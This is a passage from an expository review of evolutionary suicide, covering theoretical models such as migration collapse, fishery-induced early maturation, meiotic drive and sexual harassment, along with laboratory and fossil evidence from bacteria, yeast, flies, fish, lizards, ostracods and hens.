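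Dieckmann and Ferrière describe two ways this can destroy the network. Small local populations may shrink unless newcomers keep arriving, so a patch that has lost its immigrants cannot recover. Alternatively, smaller local populations may suffer catastrophes more often, so a drop in immigration empties more patches.

A simplified example shows why the network fails abruptly. Suppose each occupied patch sends out 60 migrants a year, 80% of them die on the way, and the survivors spread evenly over all patches. If all patches are occupied, each receives 12 migrants a year. If an empty patch needs at least 10 a year to regain a growing population, the network can recover as long as no more than a sixth of its patches are empty.

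If selection now reduces the number of migrants to 45 per patch, only 9 newcomers arrive in each patch even when every patch is occupied, so a patch emptied by a catastrophe stays empty. An empty patch sends out no migrants, so fewer arrive everywhere else. The remaining patches may still be full, but catastrophes now empty them one after another.

Selection does not restore migration in time. A migrant cannot found a population in an empty patch alone, and most others have stayed in their home patches. Migration therefore benefits the network much more than it benefits the individual migrant.

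### Early breeding and attractive males

A fishery can create a threshold of its own if it removes the same weight of fish per unit of time, whatever the size of the stock. A catch of 100 tonnes takes 10% of a stock of 1,000 tonnes but 20% of a stock of 500, so fishing pressure rises as the stock shrinks. Dieckmann and Ferrière review a 2002 model of such a fishery by Ernande and colleagues. In the model, fish that mature younger and smaller are more likely to breed before they are caught, so selection favours them. But smaller adults reproduce more slowly, and the stock can evolve to extinction.

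Dieckmann and Ferrière also expect evolutionary suicide to occur through sexual selection. Suppose a gene lowers survival by 5% in both sexes but brings males 20% more matings. Males with the gene leave about 14% more young than other males, and females with it leave 5% fewer. The gene spreads because its average effect is positive, but once all males have it, none has a mating advantage and the females still leave fewer young. This outcome is less likely where other genes can switch the trait off in females, and Dieckmann and Ferrière note that such genes often evolve.

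### Prey that eliminate their predator

Prey that evolve to be more cautious can drive their predator extinct. *Coevolution of the reckless prey and the patient predator* models the stand-off after a failed attack, when the prey hides and the predator waits. The stand-off ends when the predator leaves or the prey tries to escape, risking death. The rates at which the prey gives up hiding and the predator gives up waiting both evolve.

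Waiting does not harm the prey in this model, so selection favours prey that hold out longer as long as predators eventually leave. Predators, however, lose hunting time while they wait. For example, suppose predators encounter prey at a rate of 4, kill 20% of them at once, and catch half of those that try to escape from a stand-off. Suppose the predators also die at a rate of 0.2, produce one offspring per kill, and spend 0.1 units of time handling each catch. If both sides give up at a rate of 1, a rare predator among abundant prey reproduces at a rate of 0.58. If the prey evolve never to give up, that rate falls to 0.19, which is below the predator's death rate.

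The predator could survive by evolving too. If it waited only a quarter as long before leaving, it would reproduce at a rate of 0.43. But a rare predator produces few mutants, so it may not adapt in time.

Dieckmann and Ferrière point out that this kind of evolutionary murder can combine with evolutionary suicide if the predator's numbers drop abruptly at the boundary. The predator's own adaptation may then help push it across the boundary.

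### Plants and fungi that damage each other

Most land plants trade carbon to fungi living in their roots for phosphorus and other nutrients. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025) simulated how this trade evolves when neither side can choose or punish its partner.

In the model, one plant and one fungus grow together for ten steps. The plant is fully efficient at gathering carbon and the fungus at gathering phosphorus, but each is less efficient at gathering the other resource. Growth depends on whichever resource an organism has less of. An inherited trait determines how much of its speciality each organism gives to its partner. If the trait's value is negative, the organism takes that resource from its partner instead.

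A plant gains nothing directly from taking carbon, because phosphorus limits its growth. But carbon limits the growth of the fungus, and a smaller fungus takes less phosphorus from the plant in later steps. The plant therefore gains by harming a fungus that is harming it, and the fungus gains from harming the plant in the same way.

Suppose a plant and a fungus each start with a biomass of 1, and each is 80% efficient at gathering the resource it lacks. If neither takes from the other, each reaches 357. If in every step each takes from the other an amount equal to 30% of its own biomass, each reaches only 58. A mutant plant that takes 40% from a fungus that still takes 30% reaches 149, and the fungus stops growing at 3.5. Such mutants spread in both species, but when all plants and fungi take 40%, each reaches only 29. At 80%, neither can grow, which counts as extinction in the model.

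Whether mutual destruction happens depends on where evolution starts. Grasso and colleagues tested 231 combinations of efficiencies and found a stable, mutually beneficial trade in 66% of them and no stable trade in 25%. Populations that already benefited from each other tended to stay that way. Mutual destruction was possible in most combinations, but only if the populations entered or came close to the range in which both sides take. That range was larger when the partners were more self-sufficient.

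The plants' growth declines smoothly to zero in this example, but selection does not reverse as it does near a smooth boundary in Dieckmann and Ferrière's proof. The growth equations pair every plant with a fungus, however rare either species becomes. If scarcity left some plants without a partner, those plants could grow to 357 and the species might survive. Grasso and colleagues also acknowledge that partner choice or sanctions might prevent the extinction.

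### The cases compared

Of the species whose adaptation causes an extinction in these models, only the prey that outwait their predator survive it.

| Trait favoured by selection | Private gain | Shared loss | Where the threshold comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making less enzyme | More food for growth | Less digested food | Too few producers cannot feed themselves |
| Helping less | Lower cost of helping | Less help with breeding | Without enough help, births fall below deaths |
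| Foraging less | Less exposure to predators | More predators free to hunt | Scarce prey cannot keep predators busy |
| Migrating less | No risk of dying on the way | Fewer settlers for empty patches | Small local populations need newcomers or suffer more catastrophes |
| Maturing earlier | Breeding before capture | Slower reproduction | A fixed catch takes a larger share of a smaller stock |
| Hiding longer from a predator | Fewer deaths in stand-offs | None for the prey, but the predator loses hunting time | The predator's births fall below its deaths |
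| Taking more from a partner | The partner takes less later | Less growth for both | Each takes everything the other needs to grow |

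## Has evolutionary suicide been observed?

In laboratory experiments, selfish genes have spread through populations of bacteria and insects and driven them extinct, but the experimenters had added those genes. Nobody appears to have observed, in the laboratory or in the wild, the whole process that the models describe, in which a viable population evolves to extinction through many small steps.

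### What a demonstration requires

Suppose the snails in the lake had died out and a biologist suspected that natural selection was the cause. She would need evidence that snails inherited their grazing intensity, and that hard grazing became common because hard grazers left more young, not because a flood washed them in from another lake. She would also need to show that the snails would otherwise have survived. For that she would need a second lake with the same plants and weather, where the snails still graze lightly and are still alive.

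Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely compare populations with and without a harmful trait, because a population can carry the trait and die of something else. Even in the laboratory, small cultures sometimes die by chance, so experimenters need several cultures with the trait and several without it.

An experiment can meet all these requirements and still test only part of the theory. Most experiments begin by adding a ready-made cheater to a healthy population, which corresponds to adding a snail that grazes at 2.05 to residents that graze at 1.95. This shows whether a type that could not live on its own can take over and destroy the population, but not whether selection would have brought the residents to 1.95.

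### Bacteria that cheat during famine

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a predatory soil bacterium. When food runs out, its cells gather into mounds called fruiting bodies, and some become tough spores that survive starvation. Some mutants contribute little to building the fruiting bodies but, when mixed with normal cells, become spores more often than the normal cells do. Many of these mutants form few or no spores without normal cells.

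Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed cheating strains with the normal strain, took the mixtures through several rounds of starvation, germination and regrowth, and counted both types after each phase. The outcome depended on the cheater: some cheaters became common and hardly affected the size of the population, and others persisted after a severe crash. Some cheaters died out while the normal strain survived, and in other mixtures both types died out.

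The mixtures that died out are among the best evidence for evolutionary suicide. Cheating is heritable, cheaters increase because they leave more spores, and the normal strain can survive the same famines on its own. Extinction required no outside shock beyond starvation, which the species is adapted to survive. But the experimenters chose the cheaters and added them to the mixtures, and the other outcomes show that a cheater's success is not enough to drive a population extinct.

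*Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs* describes a cheater strain that accumulated 14 mutations while evolving in a nutrient-rich liquid. It lost the ability to form fruiting bodies by itself but could exploit its ancestor during starvation. Because it evolved with plenty of food, it had not evolved by cheating starving neighbours. Selection for cheating began only when experimenters mixed it with normal cells and starved the mixture.

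That mixture crashed but did not die out. A descendant of the cheater acquired one more mutation, which disabled a small RNA molecule that had been blocking spore formation. The new strain, which the researchers named "phoenix", could form fruiting bodies and spores without help. If this mutation had not arisen in time, the crash would have counted as an extinction, so an experiment with few replicates can easily overstate or understate the risk of extinction.

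Bacteria that are not cheaters can also ruin a mixed population. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) took nine strains of the same species from widely separated places and starved them in all 36 possible pairs. Each strain could form spores well on its own. In most pairs, the strains harmed each other, which lowered total spore production and sometimes killed the whole population. These harmful traits had evolved in nature, but not through competition between these strains. The experiment therefore shows that antagonism can be fatal, but not that selection within a population would produce such antagonism.

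In a different bacterium, the cheaters arose without help from the experimenters. Rainey and Rainey (2003), in *Evolution of cooperation and conflict in experimental bacterial populations*, grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in unshaken tubes of broth. Mutants that produce a sticky substance form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Further mutants then arise that stop making the substance but stay in the mat. They grow faster, so they spread until the mat weakens and sinks. The population survives because the bacteria can also live in the broth below.

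Recent work suggests that laboratory conditions may exaggerate the danger. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) reports that what *Myxococcus* cells experienced before they starved affects whether one strain can cheat another. Cheating may be weaker or absent if some of the cells have just fed on nutrient-poor prey. Most experiments grow the bacteria on rich food first, so cheating may be less common in soil than those experiments suggest.

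*Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits* (2026) follows the theory more closely by letting *Myxococcus* populations evolve without an added cheater. The researchers took the populations through ten cycles of growth, starvation, germination and predation on other bacteria, passing either 1% or 15% of the cells from one cycle to the next. In the populations cut to 1%, growth and spore formation held steady or improved. About 100,000 cells still got through each time, enough for a cheater to compete with the other cells. Ten cycles may be too few for gradual decay to show, but selection in these populations did not favour the loss of spore formation.

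### Yeast that share digested sugar

A yeast experiment provides the clearest comparison between populations with and without a selfish type. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, grew baker's yeast on sucrose, which the cells must digest outside the cell membrane using an enzyme encoded by a single gene. A cell that makes the enzyme keeps only about 1% of the digested sugar, and the rest drifts away to its neighbours. The selfish cells, or cheaters, were yeast with that gene deleted.

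Each day, the experimenters diluted the cultures 667-fold into fresh medium. To maintain its numbers, a population had to grow 667-fold before the next dilution, which takes a little over nine doublings. Producers on their own settled at a steady density if they started dense enough and died out if they didn't. This is the same Allee effect as in the chemostat model by Schuster and colleagues.

When cheaters were present, they spread until they made up 91% of the population. But the population did not collapse, settling at about 57,800 cells per microlitre, 3% below the 59,600 for producers alone. It avoided collapse because producers keep 1% of the sugar for themselves, which producers in the chemostat model could not do. In a sparse culture there is little other sugar, so producers grow faster than cheaters and their proportion recovers.

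Some mixed cultures started too sparse to survive. In these, the producers' share rose while the whole population died out, so selection turned against cheating too late to save the population, as it did against large size in the worked example.

Sanchez and Gore then made conditions harder by diluting the settled cultures more strongly, for a single day in one test and permanently in the others.

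| Change in the daily dilution | Producers alone: survived | With cheaters: survived |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000-fold for one day | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| From 667-fold to 1,739-fold at once | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| From 667-fold to 1,333-fold, then to 1,739-fold ten days later | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The one-day shock left about 370 cells in a culture of producers and about 360 in a mixed one, but only about 31 of those 360 could make the enzyme. Chance is a poor explanation for the result, because if cheaters had no effect on which six of the twelve cultures died, all six would have been mixed in only one of 924 cases. Across ten strengths of shock, the mixed populations were about five times less resilient.

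In this experiment, cheating is heritable, selection sets how common it is, and matched populations without it survive. But this is not evolutionary suicide in the strict sense, because selection had stopped at a viable mixture, which died only when the experimenters diluted it more than usual. Selection had made the population easier to destroy but not noticeably smaller, so counting cells would not have revealed the change. The speed of the deterioration also mattered, since the mixed cultures could adjust when the experimenters increased the dilution in two steps.

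A crash caused by cheaters can help cooperation survive. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) engineered bacteria that share a compound they need to survive an otherwise lethal stress (*Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*). In both theory and experiment, the population's decline helped the producers of the compound recover. The effect depended on how the population was divided in space and on how essential the compound was, so results from a single well-mixed culture can't establish what would happen in a population spread over many places.

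### Chromosomes that bias the sex ratio

Meiotic drivers are genes that spread by getting into more than the usual half of a carrier's offspring. Normally, half of a male fruit fly's sperm carry his X chromosome and produce daughters, and half carry his Y chromosome and produce sons. A driver on the X chromosome can disable the Y-bearing sperm, so that most of his offspring are daughters who inherit the driver. It can spread even though it leaves the population short of males.

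In 1967 W. D. Hamilton calculated that an X chromosome with complete drive would bring a population to extinction. Meng and Yamashita (2025), in *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, repeated the calculation for weaker drive. They measured drive strength as the percentage of a male's sperm that carry the X chromosome. Keeping Hamilton's other assumptions, they calculated that populations would die out if drive strength was above 75% and keep growing if it was below.

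A simple example gives the same threshold. Suppose every fly carries the driver, each male can fertilize two females, and each fertilized female leaves two surviving young. At a drive strength of 75%, a population of 100 has 25 males. They fertilize 50 females, which leave 100 young, so the population stays the same size. At 80%, 20 males fertilize 40 females, which leave 80 young, and the population shrinks by a fifth each generation. At 60%, there are enough males to fertilize all 60 females, which leave 120 young. When Meng and Yamashita varied how many females a male can fertilize and how many young a female has, the threshold was higher than 75%.

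They studied a driver of this kind called *Stellate*, whose protein disables sperm. Sperm form in two cell divisions. In the first, the protein usually ends up in the cell with the Y chromosome. In the second, it usually goes to only one of that cell's two daughter cells, which spares the other. A typical set of four sperm therefore loses one of its two Y-bearing sperm, and two thirds of the survivors carry the X chromosome. Measured drive strength averaged 73% and ranged from 56% to 82%.

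The average is slightly below the modelled threshold, and part of the range is above it. As a second safeguard, genes on the Y chromosome normally silence *Stellate*. Meng and Yamashita propose that the driver's built-in weakness keeps it from destroying its hosts. Survivorship bias could produce the same pattern, since a population with a stronger, unsuppressed driver might already be extinct.

In *Experimental population genetics of meiotic drive systems* (1977), Terrence Lyttle tested a driver on the Y chromosome in actual populations of flies. He used males in which a rearrangement had linked the Y chromosome to Segregation Distorter, a natural driver on another chromosome. These males fathered only sons. When he put them in population cages with normal flies, their share of the males rose in each generation. The populations generally died out within about seven generations for lack of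 females.

This can happen so quickly because males with the driver father only sons. If every male fathers 100 young, a normal male has 50 sons and a male with the driver has 100, so the ratio of driving to normal males doubles every generation. If one male in ten carries the driver at the start, 93% carry it after seven generations, and only about 3% of the next generation are daughters.

Lyttle's cage experiments come close to fully demonstrating evolutionary suicide. The driving chromosome was heritable, its spread matched a standard equation for selection, and the shortage of females it caused explains the extinction. The chromosome worked less well against flies descended from wild populations, some of which already carried genes that suppress it.

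More recently, researchers have built genes to eliminate populations. Kyrou and colleagues (2018), in *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex*, released such a gene into two cages of malaria mosquitoes. The gene copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it. Females with two copies are sterile. The gene reached every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and both populations collapsed.

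Whether these cases count as evolutionary suicide depends on whether the definition requires selection to favour the individual or only the gene. A driver benefits only itself, and males with Lyttle's chromosome had no more offspring than other males, so a definition that requires each step to help the individual excludes drivers. But biologists who regard the gene as the unit of selection have no reason to treat a driver differently from a gene that makes its carrier graze harder. Under either definition, a single large change carried these populations across the boundary, and the experimenters had made or chosen that change.

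### The fish with an extra growth gene

In the well-known "Trojan gene" example, extinction occurred only in a mathematical model. Muir and Howard (1999), in *Possible ecological risks of transgenic organism release when transgenes affect mating success*, studied Japanese medaka, a small fish, with an added growth-hormone gene. In their measurements, young with the gene were about 30% less likely to survive than ordinary young. They based the mating advantage of large size on ordinary fish, among which large males got about four times as many matings as small ones.

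Muir and Howard then calculated what would happen if 60 of the transgenic fish joined a wild population of 60,000. In their calculation, the gene spread because males with it mated more often, but more and more of the young died, and the population was extinct after about 40 generations.

The mating advantage was the weakest part of this argument until 2004, when Howard, DeWoody and Muir measured it in transgenic males and found that it was large. Ordinary males sometimes fertilized eggs by sneaking up on a mating pair, but in the updated model this only slowed the spread of the gene.

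The extinction also depends on how the population responds to the loss of young. In a crowded pond, many young fish die from overcrowding. If a pair in an uncrowded pond can leave four surviving young, a 30% loss still leaves 2.8, more than the two needed to replace the parents. The population would shrink but persist. It dies out only if an uncrowded pair leaves fewer than about 2.9 young before the loss.

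A later experiment shows that measuring only part of mating success can mislead. Howard and colleagues (2015), in *Mate competition and evolutionary outcomes in genetically modified zebrafish*, studied fish with a gene that makes them glow red. Females preferred the red males when males could not interfere with one another. When males competed, ordinary males chased the red ones away and fathered 2.4 times as many young. The red type disappeared from 17 of 18 populations within 15 generations, whereas a forecast based on female preference alone would have predicted that the gene would spread. This gene was not a Trojan gene, so the result doesn't refute the 1999 prediction.

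### Male aggression in lizards

Le Galliard and colleagues (2005), in *Sex ratio bias, male aggression, and population collapse in lizards*, set up enclosed populations of common lizards, some with too many males and others with too many females. In the populations with too many males, the males attacked females while mating, and the females survived less well and had fewer young. The researchers had expected the surplus males to fight one another until the ratio evened out, but the males were no more likely to die or leave, so the excess of males grew.

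The enclosed populations did not go extinct in the experiment, but when Le Galliard and colleagues used the measured rates in simulations, these predicted a high risk of extinction. Rankin and colleagues classify the case as a "component tragedy", in which selfish competition lowers a population's success without destroying it. They reserve "collapsing tragedy" for the complete loss of the resource or cooperation.

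A more basic limitation of the study as evidence for evolutionary suicide is that the experimenters set the sex ratio, so they did not observe selection making males more aggressive. They showed that male behaviour can damage a population once males are too common. To demonstrate evolutionary suicide, researchers would have to show that aggression is heritable, that aggressive males leave more young, and that their success pushes the population past the point of recovery.

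### Why wild cases are hard to establish

In 2005, López-Sepulcre and Rankin wrote that evolutionary suicide had not been tested by observation, although they thought three recent studies made it plausible. They said it had not been tested because it is hard to follow adaptation as it happens and to identify the exact cause of an extinction. A field study would have to do both in the same population.

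Suppose a fish stock starts maturing earlier while its catch remains fixed, as in the fishery model, and then collapses. Warmer water, a new disease or a few heavy catches might explain the collapse as well as evolution does. The earlier maturity might not even be genetic, because well-fed fish can also mature sooner. To tell these explanations apart, a biologist would need breeding records from before the collapse and a similar stock that had not evolved, but it is usually too late to obtain these by the time anyone suspects evolutionary suicide.

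Rankin and colleagues reply that examples should be scarce, because a complete collapse often destroys what biologists would have studied. For example, suppose one population in a hundred evolves to extinction every century and takes five years to crash. A survey of 1,000 populations would find an average of 0.5 populations in the middle of a crash, yet after 10,000 years the process would have eliminated 63% of them.

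This reply explains why good examples might be missing, but it is not evidence that evolutionary suicide occurs, because there would also be no examples if it never happened. Rankin and colleagues suggest an indirect sign. If collapses have removed populations that could not control common cheaters, the surviving species should be well defended against cheaters. Many species are, but such defences can also evolve because they benefit the individuals that have them, so we can't infer from them how many undefended populations died out.

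Some observed collapses involve groups smaller than a population. Rankin and colleagues cite the Cape honey bee, whose workers can stop helping a colony and lay their own eggs. The colony then has too few bees doing the work, and it fails. Worker reproduction is heritable and spreads at the colony's expense, but the parasitic bees can move to other colonies, so their lineage may prosper after the colony dies. This is closer to a parasite killing its host than to a population destroying itself.

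They also mention cancer, which kills organisms through the selfish growth of their own cells. The case is fairly strong if the population is the tumour. Its cells inherit mutations, the fastest-growing cells spread, and the tumour dies with the patient, who would probably have lived longer without it. But a person's cells all die with that person eventually, so a tumour only hastens the end of a cell population that would have died out anyway, whereas the snails could have lived in the lake for as long as the lake lasted.

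### The fossil ostracods

Fossils let researchers study many completed extinctions at once. Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018), in *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, examined 93 species of ostracods, tiny crustaceans with hinged shells, from the Late Cretaceous of what is now the southern United States. In the group they studied, males have larger or longer shells than females where more of the male's body is taken up by reproductive organs, so the difference between the shells gives a rough measure of how much males invest in competing to father young.

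The species with the highest male investment had an estimated extinction rate ten times that of the species with the lowest, which implies that they lasted a tenth as long on average. The finding also addresses a dispute about whether sexual selection makes extinction more or less likely. Sexual selection could lower the risk because harmful mutations may disappear from a population faster when healthy males win most of the matings.

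The difference in shells existed before the species died out, but a correlation across species cannot establish that male investment caused the extinctions. Species with high investment may also have had smaller ranges or narrower diets, and statistical adjustment can account only for differences that researchers have measured.

The comparison also doesn't show how each species died. In evolutionary suicide, male investment should have kept rising until the species crossed a boundary. But a species whose investment had stopped rising long before could also have been at greater risk, if it had fewer resources left when the climate or sea level changed. It would then resemble the yeast with cheaters, which lived in a stable state that selection had made fragile. To distinguish the two, palaeontologists would need to measure shells from successive layers of rock to see whether the difference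 between the sexes was still growing when each species disappeared.

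## What stops escalation before a population collapses?

If ordinary selection can destroy a population, why have so many species lasted for millions of years? Many species may have destroyed themselves, so we see only the survivors. Alternatively, something may stop the escalation in most populations before they collapse.

*Aggressive male mating behavior can endanger species* (2011), a University of Zurich press release, reports that male seed beetles severely injure females during mating. It says such conflict is uncommon because species in which females suffered too many injuries have driven themselves extinct. But males may rarely have evolved such harmful behaviour in the first place.

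The second answer is easier to test, because a model can include a brake or leave it out. Earlier examples had two brakes: harm to the individual that grows faster than its competitive advantage, and a shortage of rivals to beat. Other brakes depend on how the victims or the resource respond, or on how the population is divided.

### Females that resist harassment

*Sexual Conflict and the Tragedy of the Commons* (Rankin, Dieckmann and Kokko, 2011) models males that harass females to get more matings. A male's mating success relative to other males is proportional to yᵘ, where y is the level of harassment. Harassment adds cy to his death rate and kyM/F to each female's, where M and F are the densities of males and females. Crowding raises everyone's death rate equally.

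Harassment becomes dangerous when it kills more females than males. Males then outnumber females, so more males harass each remaining female, and females die even faster. The next table applies the model to a population in which each female has one offspring per unit of time, half of them sons, with k = 1 and c = 0.5.

| Harassment y | Males per 100 females | Extra female death rate | Density compared with no harassment |
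|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 115 | 0.11 | 77% |
| 0.15 | 133 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.1716 | 171 | 0.29 | 41% |

The last row marks a fold. At any higher level of harassment, the ratio of males to females rises without limit and the population dies out.

When equal numbers of sons and daughters are born, this boundary exists only if k is greater than c. If harassment harms males more than females, males become scarce and each female suffers less. The boundary also disappears if harassment depends on the density of males rather than their number per female, because males in a sparse population then rarely encounter females.

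Rankin and colleagues state that extinction also requires accelerating returns to harassment (u > 1). However, their equations appear to allow extinction under diminishing returns too. In the example, selection favours more harassment at the boundary whenever u is above 0.29.

Now let females evolve resistance, x, between 0 and 1. Resistance reduces the harm from harassment by a fraction dx, but it also reduces a female's number of young by a fraction ax. The cost may be large, as when bedbugs grow a harder shell, or small, as when female seed beetles kick males away. If b is the number of young per female, the selection gradient for resistance is

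g(x) = dkyM/F − ab/2

The first term is the deaths that resistance prevents, and the second is the reduction in daughters it causes. Selection therefore favours resistance only once harassment is severe enough. If full resistance prevents 80% of the harm and reduces the number of young by 20%, selection begins to favour it at y = 0.107, well before the boundary.

With u = 0.4, for example, females can evolve full resistance, and harassment then settles at about 0.45, more than 2.5 times the level that would have destroyed the population without resistance. The population survives, but with 71 males per 100 females and two thirds of the density it would have without harassment.

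Female resistance can fail to stop escalation if females evolve too slowly, because males may reach the boundary before resistance has spread. It can also fail if it reduces the number of young a female has by too much. If full resistance reduced that number by more than about 47%, selection would not favour it anywhere below the boundary.

### Predators that eat their own young

Behaviour unrelated to resisting harm sometimes limits escalation as a side effect. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* models a predator that competes with another species for food when young and hunts that species as an adult. A body that is good at gathering food in youth is bad at catching prey in adulthood, and selection acts on this trade-off.

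In one version, adults eat only the competing species and keep it rare. The young then have plenty of food but the adults have little prey, so selection favours better hunters even though their young feed less well. Eventually the young feed so badly that the population crosses a fold. The competitors multiply and eat so much of the shared food that young predators cannot grow, so the predators can't return.

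If the adults also eat their own young, they control the competitors less tightly. Food becomes scarcer for the young, so selection favours better feeding in youth. The trait settles at a value where the predators survive.

In another version, adults can also eat the food that their young eat. The predators eliminate the competitors and then, having no prey, gradually lose the ability to hunt. Once they can barely hunt, the competitors come back and displace them. Cannibals keep the ability because they hunt their own young, so they continue to keep the competitors out.

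Cannibalism protects a population only if adults eat enough of their young, and they must eat more when food is poorer or the trade-off is stronger. Some predators do not need this protection because their adults gather the shared food so well that a predator that stops hunting becomes the better competitor for it. In other cases, evolution stops non-cannibals just short of the point of collapse, where any disturbance may push them past it.

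In the model, the adults' preference for eating their young is fixed, so the model shows that cannibalism can protect a population, but not that cannibalism evolves for this reason.

### When depletion changes what pays

In the harvesting model, a consumer gained by taking more no matter how little was left. Escalation can reverse if depletion makes restraint the better choice for the individual. Theorists study this possibility in games with environmental feedback. *Spatial Pattern Formation in Eco-Evolutionary Games with Environment-Driven Motion* (Yao and Cooney, 2025) traces these games to a 2016 model by Weitz and coauthors.

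Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations*, describe a version with two quantities. The fraction of users who show restraint is x, and the state of the resource is m, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). In a large, well-mixed population they change at the rates

dm/dt = m(1 − m)[θx − (1 − x)]

dx/dt = (1/ε) x(1 − x)(1 − 2m)[A(1 − x) + Bx]

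Here θ is the rate at which restrained users restore the resource, relative to the rate at which overusers degrade it. When ε is small, behaviour changes faster than the resource does. When the resource is full, A is the advantage of overuse for someone who meets an overuser, and B is the advantage for someone who meets a restrained user. The factor 1 − 2m reverses both advantages when the resource falls below one half.

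If A and B are positive, overusers do better than restrained users when the resource is plentiful and worse when it is scarce. With θ = 1, overusers spread while the resource is above one half, and the resource begins to shrink once they are in the majority. Below one half, restrained users spread, and the resource recovers once they are in the majority. Wang and colleagues prove that this cycle repeats forever.

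If A and B are negative, scarcity leads to more overuse. Hungry people who fish a depleted lake, for example, may be less able to hold back than people who fish a full one. Depending on where it starts, the population ends up with either a full resource that everyone uses with restraint or a depleted one that everyone overuses.

The endless cycles are safe only because the resource in these equations can never reach zero. If A, B, θ and ε all equal 1, and half the users are restrained and the resource is at 0.9 at the start, the resource falls to 0.1 in every cycle. In the harvesting model, the resource could not recover from below 0.125, so it would die out in the first cycle. To prevent extinction, the payoffs must reverse early enough for behaviour to change before the resource falls below its threshold.

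Limiting each individual to a few neighbours can dampen swings in cooperation. *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (Betz, Fu and Masuda, 2026) models a population in which each pair of neighbours shares its own small environment, either rich or depleted. When everyone interacts with everyone, cooperation may rise and fall indefinitely, or the population may end up with only cooperators or only defectors. Sparse networks can instead produce a stable, intermediate level of cooperation. However, the model's assumptions rule out irreversible collapse, because a depleted environment always has some chance of recovering.

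Movement can also cancel the benefits of space. Yao and Cooney modelled harvesters who move towards better patches. If low-effort harvesters respond more strongly to patch quality than high-effort ones, they gather in some places and keep the resource rich there. But across the whole area, the average resource level, the average payoff and the number of harvesters can end up lower than if nobody had moved.

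### Soil microbes that do not mix

The chemostat model showed that microbes lose a shared enzyme when cheaters and producers eat the same digested food. In *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation reveals how microbial adaptation influences soil*, Abs, Leman and Ferrière (2020) asked how enzyme production survives in soil. The trait in their model is the share of absorbed carbon that a cell uses to make the enzyme.

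They first simulated a single isolated site with about ten cells, each of which initially used half its carbon to make enzyme. A cell that makes less enzyme than its neighbours always grows faster than they do. In most of the ten runs with mutation, enzyme production fell to the lowest viable level and the population died out. Without mutation, the populations generally persisted.

They then linked 100 sites in a grid. Digested food leaks between neighbouring sites. A new cell can move to a neighbouring site only if that site is empty or a small disturbance has just killed the cells there, so two strains never share a site. A strain that makes more enzyme has more food in its own sites, grows faster there and sends out more colonists. The cells in a site are close relatives, so each cell's enzyme mainly feeds others that make it too.

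Cells evolve to make more enzyme when less food leaks away. When Abs and colleagues cut the rate of leakage a hundredfold, the share of carbon that cells evolved to devote to enzyme rose from 2% to 20%. With too much leakage, selection favoured making less and less enzyme. If moving cells could enter occupied sites, cheaters would always spread and the whole population on the grid would die out.

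The simulations may make cooperation look safer than it is. In the invasion that the paper illustrates, the mutants start with five sites to themselves. In nature, a new cheater would arise in a site full of producers and could initially spread at their expense. It might still die out by chance, because each site holds so few cells.

### Hens selected by the cage

Poultry breeders can select individual hens or whole cages. Suppose that 12 peaceful hens in a cage each lay 250 eggs a year, and that an aggressive hen lays 20 more but reduces the output of each cage-mate by 10. In a cage with one aggressive hen, she lays 270 eggs and the other 11 lay 240 each. A breeder who selects the best hen will choose her, even though each hen would lay only 160 eggs if all 12 were aggressive. A breeder who selects the best cage will reject hers, because it produces 2,910 eggs and a cage of peaceful hens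 produces 3,000.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment, begun in 1982, that selected whole cages of White Leghorn laying hens. Muir housed the daughters of each father together and then kept or rejected the whole family. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth.

Better survival also means more eggs. If deaths are spread evenly over the year, an average of 66% of the hens are alive in a cage with 68% mortality, compared with 96% at 8.8% mortality. Egg production per hen housed would therefore rise by about 45% even if living hens laid no faster. In a companion paper, Hester, Muir and colleagues (1996) describe the selected line as more productive in shared cages, with better survival and less feather loss.

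The experiment shows that a population can contain inherited variation for living together peacefully, and that a breeder can use it quickly. The result depended on caging hens with their sisters. A hen that harmed her cage-mates harmed her own sisters, and the whole family could lose its place in the next generation. Selecting among cages therefore also meant selecting among groups of relatives.

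Muir compared the selected line with unselected hens, not with a line bred from the best individual layers. The unselected hens also lived alone, so we can't tell from them how much mortality in shared cages would have changed without selection. Craig and Muir (1996), a companion paper, added a commercial strain and compared the behaviour of the three stocks in single cages and in cages of 12. But the commercial strain had a separate ancestry, so any difference could be due to ancestry as well as the method of selection.

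### A sex-ratio distorter that stays weak

Meng and Yamashita's work on fruit flies suggests that a selfish gene's own weakness can keep it from destroying a population. On average, the sex-ratio driver *Stellate* is slightly too weak to do so in their model, but it still spreads. A weak driver in the model replaces every other version of the X chromosome, only more slowly than a strong one.

*Stellate* is weak because its protein usually leaves one of the two daughter cells unharmed in the second cell division. Producing much more of the protein does not overcome this limit, because the divisions then fail completely and the male is sterile.

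Because this limit is part of how the driver works, breeding cannot separate the two. That makes it more dependable than a suppressor gene elsewhere on the chromosomes, which breeding can separate from the driver.

Selection within a population would favour a stronger driver than *Stellate*, so the danger to the population doesn't explain why *Stellate* is weak. If all males father the same number of young, a male with a 90% driver passes his X chromosome to 23% more of them than a male with a 73% driver, which is *Stellate*'s average strength. Either flies cannot easily produce a stronger version, as the sterility suggests, or the populations that produced one have died out.

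### Can selection between populations remove suicidal traits?

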